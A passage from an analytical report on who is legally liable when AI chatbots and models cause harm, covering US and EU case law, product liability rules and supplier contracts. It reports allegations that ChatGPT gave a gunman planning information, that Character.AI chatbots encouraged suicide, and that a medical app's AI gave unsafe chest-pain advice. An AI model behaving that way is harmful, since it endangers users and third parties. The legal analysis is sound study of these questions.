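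These questions may not arise for a supplier that publishes its model's weights for download. When the model runs on the customer's computers, the supplier gives nobody access to a server, so it might not be running an interactive computer service.

### Helping somebody else do wrong

A company can argue that somebody else committed the wrong even when the words are its own. American law makes a person liable for aiding and abetting only if they knowingly helped. The Supreme Court applied this rule to internet platforms in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which it decided on the same day as *Gonzalez*.

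An ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law against knowingly giving substantial help to terrorists. They argued that the companies knew ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that defendants are liable only if they consciously and culpably take part in the wrong. The platforms were open to almost anyone, ISIS received no special treatment, and the recommendation algorithms matched users with content regardless of what it was. Knowing in general that some users were terrorists did not make the companies liable, and they had no separate duty to remove those users.

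Thomas left room for a company to be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would amount to helping with a foreseeable attack.

OpenAI's position in the litigation over a shooting at Florida State University resembles this reasoning. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people there in April 2025. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims and about guns and ammunition, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026 (*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) reports that her claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design and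 failure to warn.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes a broader argument it later made against three suits over the shooting, that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In a statement to the press, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of legitimate users and said its answers contained information widely available online, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). No ruling on OpenAI's requests for dismissal appears to have come by early December.

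The argument about knowledge is OpenAI's best. Reason's article contends that ChatGPT answered neutrally and that Ikner's questions did not obviously reveal a murderous intent. But in *Taamneh*, Twitter carried messages that ISIS members had written, while ChatGPT wrote its own replies to one man's questions. And Joshi's negligence claim requires only that OpenAI owed a duty of care and could reasonably have foreseen harm, not that it knew about the attack. *Taamneh* is more relevant to Florida's separate suit, which accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

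It is also unclear what a company knows when only its software has processed the messages. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that an automated system had reviewed the scam advertisements, so no employee had noticed anything suspicious. Judge Seeborg called this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a machine's processing counts as knowledge. A court could accept that OpenAI's staff never saw Ikner's questions and still ask what its monitoring system should have flagged.

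OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a defence Joshi disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This defence fits awkwardly with Section 230, because if ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's speech, they did not come from another content provider. OpenAI could avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information.

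*Taamneh* would not protect the assistant's company in the chest-pain case. Like the Betamax decision, it concerns liability for helping someone else do wrong, and this case involves no other wrongdoer.

### Europe's exemption for storage

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects platforms more narrowly than Section 230 does. Article 6 exempts a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, from liability for that information. The exemption applies only if the company does not know of the illegal content, or acts quickly to remove it or block access once it does. A platform that leaves up a libellous post after a complaint usually avoids liability in the United States but risks losing its exemption in the EU.

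If someone uploads a libellous document to a general assistant, the assistant's company can claim the exemption for the stored file but not for the assistant's answer, because the user did not supply the answer. The preamble to the regulation excludes information that comes from the service provider itself. The related exemption for companies that merely transmit information does not cover the answer either, since it requires them not to modify what they transmit.

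A platform such as Hugging Face has a better claim to this protection than a model provider, because other companies upload the models it stores. The exemption would protect Hugging Face from liability for an illegal file, but whoever made the model would still be responsible for it.

Losing the exemption does not in itself make a provider liable, because liability depends on other EU law and on national law. Marcus, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, mentions a German decision that held companies liable for their chatbots' errors. He argues that the result could be the same under American law because Section 230 covers only what third parties say.

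### Whether a supplier is better placed

| Protection | Company answering through its own assistant | Supplier of a model inside another firm's application |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Weak for answers, stronger for text that users supply | Arguable when the harmful text came from the customer, weak when the model introduced the error |
| Limits on liability for aiding | Useful when a user commits the wrong, irrelevant when the answer itself does the harm | Useful when the application's maker or its user commits the wrong |
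| EU hosting exemption | Covers stored files, not answers | Covers stored files, not answers |

The supplier is better placed than the seller of an assistant, mostly because another company stands between it and the injured person. If the symptom application's maker advertises falsely or practises medicine without a licence, the supplier can argue, in a defence close to Twitter's, that it sold the same access to thousands of firms and knew nothing of this one's conduct.

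A model supplier only partly resembles an internet platform. It has contracts with its customers, bills them and often monitors how they use the model, so it may know more about them than Twitter knew about ISIS. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the court in the Character.AI case distinguished *Taamneh* when it considered Google's cloud services to the chatbot company, because those services, unlike Twitter's, were not open to everyone. A supplier that sells standard access through an API can still argue that it treats all customers alike. That argument would be much harder for a supplier whose engineers helped adapt the model to diagnose chest pain.

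## When has the law reached the company behind the product?

A model supplier's best defence is often that another company stands between it and the injured person. Uber, Amazon and a German credit agency made similar arguments about their distance from a passenger, a buyer or a borrower, and all three lost. Each court focused on a different aspect of the company's role, so whether the law reaches a model supplier depends on which of these rulings a court applies.

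### Control over the service

In 2014 an association of Barcelona taxi drivers sued Uber, whose app connected passengers with people driving their own cars. Neither Uber nor the drivers had the licences that Barcelona required for taxi services. Uber might have avoided the licensing rules if it counted as an online intermediary service, because EU law limits the conditions that member states can impose on such services.

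The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), ruled that Uber was offering transport. The judges accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is, in principle, a separate service from driving, but found that without the app these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have taken them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the rides. It set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers because of their cars or conduct.

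Airbnb won a similar case two years later. A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without a licence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019), a press release on the judgment, explains that hosts and guests had many other ways of finding each other, some of them long-standing. Airbnb did not set or cap rents or choose the hosts. Its insurance, payment service and tool for estimating a rent were only extras. France had also not notified the Commission of its licensing law, although EU rules required it to.

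The supplier of the symptom application's model looks more like Airbnb than Uber. The application's maker decides what patients pay and what the application covers, and it can usually buy a comparable model elsewhere. The supplier can cut off a customer that breaks its usage policy, but that power was only one of several facts that counted against Uber. The supplier's position would be weaker if it ran a store inside its own assistant, collected the subscriptions and chose which specialised medical versions from other firms to list. Even then, losing on this test would only expose the supplier to licensing rules. Neither case decided who compensates an injured passenger or guest.

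### Decisive reliance on a score

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

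The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low.

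The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the court had treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation of its scoring, and the bank could not have given one because it generally did not have the information. Under the ruling, a company in SCHUFA's position may calculate such scores only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and only with safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

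The maker of a recruiting tool could be in the same position as SCHUFA if employers almost never interview anyone the tool ranks low. The model supplier's position is less clear. Its software produces the ranking, much as SCHUFA produced its scores, but the GDPR puts these duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, whereas a supplier that receives CVs through an API usually processes them on its customer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" with fewer duties.

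The argument about a gap still gives some reason to hold the supplier responsible, because the toolmaker can show an applicant its prompt but can't explain why the model preferred another CV. Making the supplier responsible might not close the gap, however, since the supplier may not be able to explain the ranking either.

### A place in the chain of sale

Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller called "E-Life", a name used by a Hong Kong company, Lenoge. She said it exploded several months later and burned her severely. Lenoge did not appear in court. Amazon argued that it only ran a marketplace and had not made, distributed or sold the battery.

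In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial court ruling in Amazon's favor. Under California's strict product liability law, companies that bring a defective product to consumers are liable even if they were not careless. Amazon had stored the battery Bolger bought, charged her for it, and shipped it in Amazon packaging. It kept about 40% of the price in fees and let the seller, Lenoge, contact customers only through Amazon's website.

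The court asked whether liability would serve the purposes of the rule, and did not think it mattered whether Amazon was technically a seller. It found three reasons why liability would serve them. Amazon might be the only company an injured buyer could reach. It could press sellers to improve safety, and had recently begun to require certification for replacement batteries. It could also pass the cost of compensation back to sellers through its contracts. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim rested on its own activities and not on what Lenoge wrote in the listing.

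Another California appeal court followed *Bolger* the next year in *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*. That year the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result, because Amazon had never owned the goods a third party sold through its site. *Bolger* is therefore good evidence of how California courts reason about intermediaries, but a poor guide to how courts elsewhere in the country do.

All three reasons apply to some extent to the supplier of the symptom application's model. A patient's family may find that the supplier is the only company with money, and the supplier can set safety conditions for its customers and adjust its prices or demand an indemnity. But Bolger dealt with Amazon and may never have heard of Lenoge, whereas the patient deals with the small firm and does not see the large supplier behind it, so the supplier makes no implied promise of safety to her. The California court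 also noted that a technical link in the chain is not enough without a sufficient connection to the product. Strict liability covers only physical harm to people or property, so it would not help an applicant whom the recruiting tool ranked last.

### Doing the employer's work

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that federal discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor.

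Those laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer that didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for it.

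Lin also explained that a spreadsheet maker would not be an agent if an employer used its software to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, because the maker would have taken no part in the decision. Nor would an email provider whose service delivered the rejections. Mobley's claim survived because he alleged that Workday's tools did more than apply the employer's criteria, and that they recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, which left the claim that its tools had a discriminatory effect.

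In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She let Mobley and the other plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She also held that California law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there.

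More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November the company asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. It denies that its tools consider race, age or disability. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

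The firm of forty people that sells a recruiting tool is in much the same position as Workday, and its model supplier is somewhere between Workday and the maker of a spreadsheet. Lin excused the spreadsheet's maker because a spreadsheet applies a rule that the employer chose. That reason does not cover the supplier, because a model that reads and ranks CVs makes the judgement itself. But the employer delegated the task to the toolmaker and may not know whose model the tool uses. A claimant would have to argue that the toolmaker delegated the task again, and that the supplier accepted a job it may not have known about.

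The argument could work better against the company behind a general assistant. When the chain of shops lets its recruiter paste 200 CVs into the assistant and ask for a ranking, no toolmaker comes between the company and the employer. Lin's test concerns the function the employer hands over, so it matters less that the company never advertised its assistant for hiring. The company's best reply would be that its terms forbid this use and that it never agreed to act for the employer.

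### Supplying a component

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the closest American case to a claim against a model supplier. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. The founders had worked on conversational AI at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and later the computing services the chatbots ran on.

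In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. The claim that Google had aided the company's wrongdoing also survived.

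Google denied any role in designing or managing the app. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The ruling shows that a claim against a supplier can get past the first stage, which gives a defendant a reason to settle.

Most suppliers are much less involved in their customers' products than Google allegedly was with Character.AI. If the symptom application's maker signed up for an API and wrote its own instructions, the supplier took no substantial part in the integration. The family would then have to show that the model itself was defective. The supplier could reply that a model with many uses is not defective merely because it is a bad choice for diagnosing heart attacks, just as ordinary steel is not defective because somebody made a surgical implant from it. That reply would be weaker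 if the supplier had promoted the model to health companies.

### What a model supplier may not know or control

Unlike these defendants, a typical model supplier may not know what its customers use the model for, does not set the price of their products, and has no direct contact with their users. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each difference matters to each test.

| Test | Knowing the use | Setting prices or terms | Dealing with the person affected |
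|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive influence (Uber) | Taken for granted | Central | Some weight |
| Decisive reliance (SCHUFA) | Taken for granted | None | Some weight, since SCHUFA held her data |
| Chain of sale (*Bolger*) | Little weight | Some weight | Central |
| Delegated function (*Mobley*) | Probably necessary | None | Little weight |
| Taking part in integration (*Garcia*) | Taken for granted | None | None |
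| Defective component | Little weight | None | None |

Of the three facts, ignorance helps a supplier most, but it may not last, because suppliers often monitor how customers use their models and can also learn of problems from complaints. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the same principle should apply to language models, which also complete text. A company that has published its model's weights for download is in a different position, because it may have no contact with users and no way to correct their copies.

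### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes the last row of the table much more important. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault, and software, including AI, expressly counts as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

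If the symptom application misses a heart attack and the patient dies, the family can sue the application's maker as the manufacturer. Under Article 8 it can also sue the maker of a component whose defect made the finished product defective. Components include digital services that a product needs to work, so a model that runs on the supplier's computers should qualify. If the supplier is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the Union can also be liable. When several companies are liable, the family may claim the full amount from any of them. None can exclude its liability to the family by contract, though the supplier's terms can still require the application's maker to reimburse it.

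A component maker has a defence under Article 11 if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. If the application's guideline database wrongly recommended rest and the model repeated this, the fault lies in the application's design and the model's supplier has a good defence. If the database was right and the model left out the advice to call an ambulance, the defence probably fails.

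The hard case is a model that makes too many medical mistakes. The supplier would say that choosing it for a symptom checker was a design error. The family could reply that the directive judges a product partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, and that medical use of a general-purpose model is easy to foresee. Hacker and Holweg take a middle position. They think the base model's provider should generally not be liable for risks that arise solely from a customer's context, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations.

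The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. This removes some of the advantage a supplier has as the only party that understands its model.

A supplier might still argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held under the old directive that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The comparison is weak for the symptom application, since the patient uses software that assesses her answers to a set of questions. But no court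 has yet decided the point under the new directive.

The directive does not help applicants whom a recruiting tool ranks unfairly. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for any professional purpose. Discrimination and defamation fall under other laws. According to Hacker and Holweg, discrimination law can hold any company liable that contributed significantly to the discrimination, even without fault. In most other fields, the claimant has to prove fault under national law, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive that would have made this easier.

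### Who answers for a modified model

Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. The company that makes the symptom application is already its manufacturer, so fine-tuning matters mainly because it can shift responsibility for the model away from the supplier.

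The directive relies on product safety law to define a substantial change. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or create a new hazard. Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act should supply the definition, so that a new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the directive. They would look beyond the Commission's one-third rule on computing power and count even a little fine-tuning if it makes the model noticeably more dangerous. Changing the system prompt or connecting a database usually would not count.

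That reading suits a liability law better than a pure computing threshold does, because a few thousand badly chosen medical conversations could teach a model to reassure people too readily. It also leaves a small firm less certain of its position, since the firm can estimate its computing power in advance but may discover a new danger only by testing.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability according to which version of the model causes the harm. A tester could give the same 1,000 descriptions of heart attacks to the original model and the fine-tuned one. If the original misses 2 and the fine-tuned version misses 30, the fine-tuning is the likely cause and the application's maker should pay. If both miss about 30, the fault lies in the supplier's model. If the original misses 15 and the fine-tuned version misses 30, both companies contributed and either could owe the family the full amount.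 The comparison requires a saved copy of the original model, and a small customer that uses the model through an API has to rely on the supplier to keep one.

Suppliers also change their own models. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when its product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a supplier replaces the model behind its API and the application begins to miss heart attacks, the supplier probably could not defend itself with the old model's good results. A company that only published weights for download, and cannot update the copies, could still base its defence on the version it released.

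## Does the asymmetry move risk to less accountable parties?

New liability rules may let some injured people reach a model supplier, but the duties that apply before anybody comes to harm still fall mainly on specialised firms. Critics say this protects the public badly because it moves risk to parties who are harder to hold to account. Their argument has four steps:

- people switch from specialised products to general assistants;
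- specialised firms leave the market or never enter it;
- contracts pass responsibility from model suppliers to the firms that build on them;
- those firms cannot pay when somebody is hurt.

There is strong evidence that contracts move risk, and one large bankruptcy illustrates how the party left with that risk may be unable to pay. There is less evidence that rules drive away users and firms, and much of it comes from companies that would gain from lighter rules.

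### Many people ask, but few seem to have switched

*When AI Becomes a Health Advisor* (Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer) quotes OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI staff helped to write, estimated from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations that health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up 5.7% of messages.

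Figures on legal questions are scarcer, and that study has no category for them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By December 2025 it had more than 700 entries, many involving people without lawyers. But it includes only errors that a court noticed, so it is a poor guide to how many people ask AI legal questions.

These figures show that many people use general assistants for advice, but not that they used to rely on specialised products. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, reported 1.5 million downloads by September 2023, according to *Woebot*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Even if everyone who downloaded it had moved to ChatGPT, they would be less than 1% of the people who ask it about health in a week. Most of the others probably used a search engine before, or asked nobody. So although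 the risk in general assistants is large, rules for specialised products can't have caused much of it.

### What laypeople do with the answers

How much switching matters depends on how well people do with an assistant's advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled study of this, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. It randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

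Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not recognise the right suggestion when the model made it.

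All three models date from 2024, so the percentages probably understate what people can do with current assistants. The gap between the model's score and the user's score is the more lasting finding, because testing the model alone would miss it. People who used an assistant did about as well as those who used their usual methods, which is somewhat reassuring. But no group used a specialised application, so the study can't show whether someone with chest pain is worse off after switching from such an application to an assistant.

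People may also trust bad answers. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3, a model released in 2020. Participants trusted GPT-3's inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were often willing to follow the inaccurate advice. Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people for *Objection Overruled!* (2025). Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's. Both studies measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do with their own health or money.

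### Why some specialised firms have left

Woebot Health shut down its chatbot on 30 June 2025. The chatbot had guided users through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the company's founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also said the agency had offered no guidance on testing products built on large language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports her view that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

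Her account needs one qualification. A notice in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that Woebot's products were offered without FDA clearance, so the agency did not withdraw an authorised product or bar people from using the app. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that in 2021 the agency even gave a Woebot product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review. The company apparently could not afford to turn its wellness app into an authorised treatment, which insurers and doctors would have accepted more readily.

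Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would avoid FDA regulation. If that product also helps people with their mental health, regulation will have moved a cautious specialised firm outside the rules rather than sent its users to ChatGPT.

The guidance Darcy wanted was still some way off. An FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression in November 2025, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen noted that the agency had approved no AI psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026. The group wants the FDA to require at least two randomised trials of any such product. Trials would give patients better evidence but would also add to the cost that Darcy said had closed Woebot.

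Slingshot AI withdrew its therapy chatbot Ash from Britain in January 2026, six months after launching it there. Its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like Ash. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT*, writes instead that Britain leaves little room for such products to claim that they are not medical devices. On that view, the rule was clear enough, and the company did not want to break it.

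A British user with panic attacks lost the chatbot built for therapy but could still use general assistants. In the same month, a health minister told Parliament that ChatGPT and Character AI are not regulated as medical technologies when the National Health Service has not deployed them (Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health* (2026)).

This case also provides the only direct figures on switching. Slingshot surveyed its British users, and 27% said they had turned to general-purpose AI, while 26% had gone without support. Coder, who presented the results for the Society for Digital Mental Health in 2026, gives no sample size. Slingshot also has an interest in the result, since it argues that people who can't use Ash are left with ChatGPT or nothing. Still, the result could have favoured its argument more, since most users did not turn to a general assistant.

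Yara AI, a therapy start-up with a few thousand users and less than $1 million in funds, closed in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood said that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis reaches out. In *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025), he said that Illinois's new therapy law had made it harder to raise money, although the company had already run out of money in July. OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, a much larger product that stayed open, finally persuaded him to close Yara.

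Even a model provider may hold back a specialised product while keeping its general one available. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch, and Nordberg and colleagues think regulation was the likely reason. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

These cases are reasonable evidence that rules contribute to exits, but weak evidence of how much, because Woebot and Yara also had financial problems and nobody can count the firms that never started. Many specialised products stay on the market by ignoring the rules. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app from a Hong Kong company, had an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. It gave medical advice from GPT-4 through a cartoon "AI Doctor" and had no approval as a medical device. When a tester described chest pain that got worse on the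 stairs, it suggested booking a cardiologist and resting, but doctors would have advised immediate care.

### When stricter rules for applications would backfire

Suppose that in a year an unregulated symptom application causes 3 serious harms per 1,000 users, a regulated one causes 1 and a general assistant causes 4. These numbers are invented, and only the method matters. Before regulation, 1,000 people using the application suffer 3 harms. Regulation makes the application safer but also dearer or more cautious, so a share *s* of its users moves to the assistant. The same 1,000 people now suffer

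(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 4 = 1 + 3*s* harms.

That is less than 3 as long as *s* is below (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 67%. Total harm falls to 2.5 if half of them switch and rises to 3.4 if 80% do. The break-even share depends heavily on the assumptions, as the other invented cases below show.

| Harm in unregulated application | Harm in regulated application | Harm in general assistant | Share of users who can switch before total harm rises |
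|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | No limit |

In the last two rows the assistant is no worse than the unregulated application, so regulation cannot increase harm through switching, even if every user leaves. The claim that rules for applications endanger the public by driving people to ChatGPT therefore needs evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than the applications were without the rules. Bean and colleagues did not test that. It is also not obvious, since the application and the assistant may run on the same model, and the AI Doctor gave poor advice about chest pain.

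This calculation assumes the regulated application stays on sale. If it leaves the market, as Ash did, nobody gets the safer version. On Slingshot's figure, 27% of users move to an assistant, where they suffer 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 harms per 1,000 original users. Total harm stays below 3 per 1,000 only if the remaining 73% suffer fewer than about 2.6 harms per 1,000. Some of them found other help, but people with depression who now have no support may be harmed at a higher rate.

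The sum also leaves out several things that could change the answer. It includes harms but not benefits, such as heart attacks that an assistant spots and a more cautious application would have missed. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to come to harm, although the people who switch may be the sickest or the least able to pay. It excludes everyone who used the assistant from the start. If 100,000 people ask the assistant about symptoms for every 1,000 who use the application, they suffer 400 harms, far more than the 2 that regulation can prevent in the application.

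The total also doesn't show where the harm occurs. If half the application's users switch, total harm falls from 3 to 2.5, but 2 of those 2.5 harms now happen in a product that nobody had to test for medical advice. So regulation can reduce harm overall and still shift much of what remains to the product of a company with fewer duties.

### What suppliers' contracts pass down

OpenAI's usage policy, as of 29 October 2025, prohibits using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. An earlier version barred developers who built products with its API from giving people tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the product disclosed that AI had helped.

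Journalists took the October change to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy therefore creates its own asymmetry. If the symptom application's maker lets the model tell a patient whether her chest pain needs a doctor, it has to involve a licensed professional or break its contract. ChatGPT can answer the same patient with no professional involved. OpenAI might reply that ChatGPT gives general information, not tailored advice, but an answer about one person's symptoms is hard to describe as general.

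Anthropic's usage policy contains a comparable rule. Customers who use Claude to give consumers advice in fields such as law, health care and employment must have a qualified professional review it first and must disclose the use of AI. Such rules have a reasonable purpose, since the customer is better placed than the supplier to hire a doctor. But a customer that skips the review also breaks its contract, which helps the supplier if the two end up in court.

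The financial terms matter more. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped each party's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The customer also had to cover OpenAI's losses from outsiders' claims related to the customer's application. OpenAI's promise in return mainly concerned intellectual property.

Suppose the application's maker pays its supplier $2,000 a month, and a court orders it to pay a patient's family $1.5 million for a missed heart attack (invented figures again). Even if the fault lay entirely in the model, a cap of this kind would let the maker recover at most $24,000 from the supplier, or 1.6% of the award. If the family sued the supplier instead and won, the supplier could try to recover the money from the maker under the indemnity.

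The family never signed the contract, so neither clause limits the family's claim. The contract only determines which company bears the cost, usually the smaller one. An indemnity works only if the company that gave it can pay, so if the application's maker goes bankrupt, the cost falls back on the supplier or the family.

Users of a general assistant agree to its maker's terms. OpenAI's American terms of use limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the past twelve months, whichever is greater. A free user harmed by bad advice about chest pain could then recover at most $100, but the limit may not be enforceable. British law, for example, does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

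### Character.AI and the problem of payment

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The Kentucky Attorney General, who said the company had more than 20 million monthly users, alleges in a complaint that its chatbots encouraged suicide and exposed children to sexual conduct. Several families had also sued the company, which settled with Sewell Setzer's mother in January.

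In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Losses from running the product were probably a larger cause than legal and regulatory pressure. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company was still burning through large amounts of cash even after making its product worse.

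A bankruptcy filing stops most private lawsuits against the company, and injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Smirks and Pangs, an acquisition company, bid more than $32 million for Character.AI's platform. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. The two bids would bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash, less than the reported debts even before any jury awards damages.

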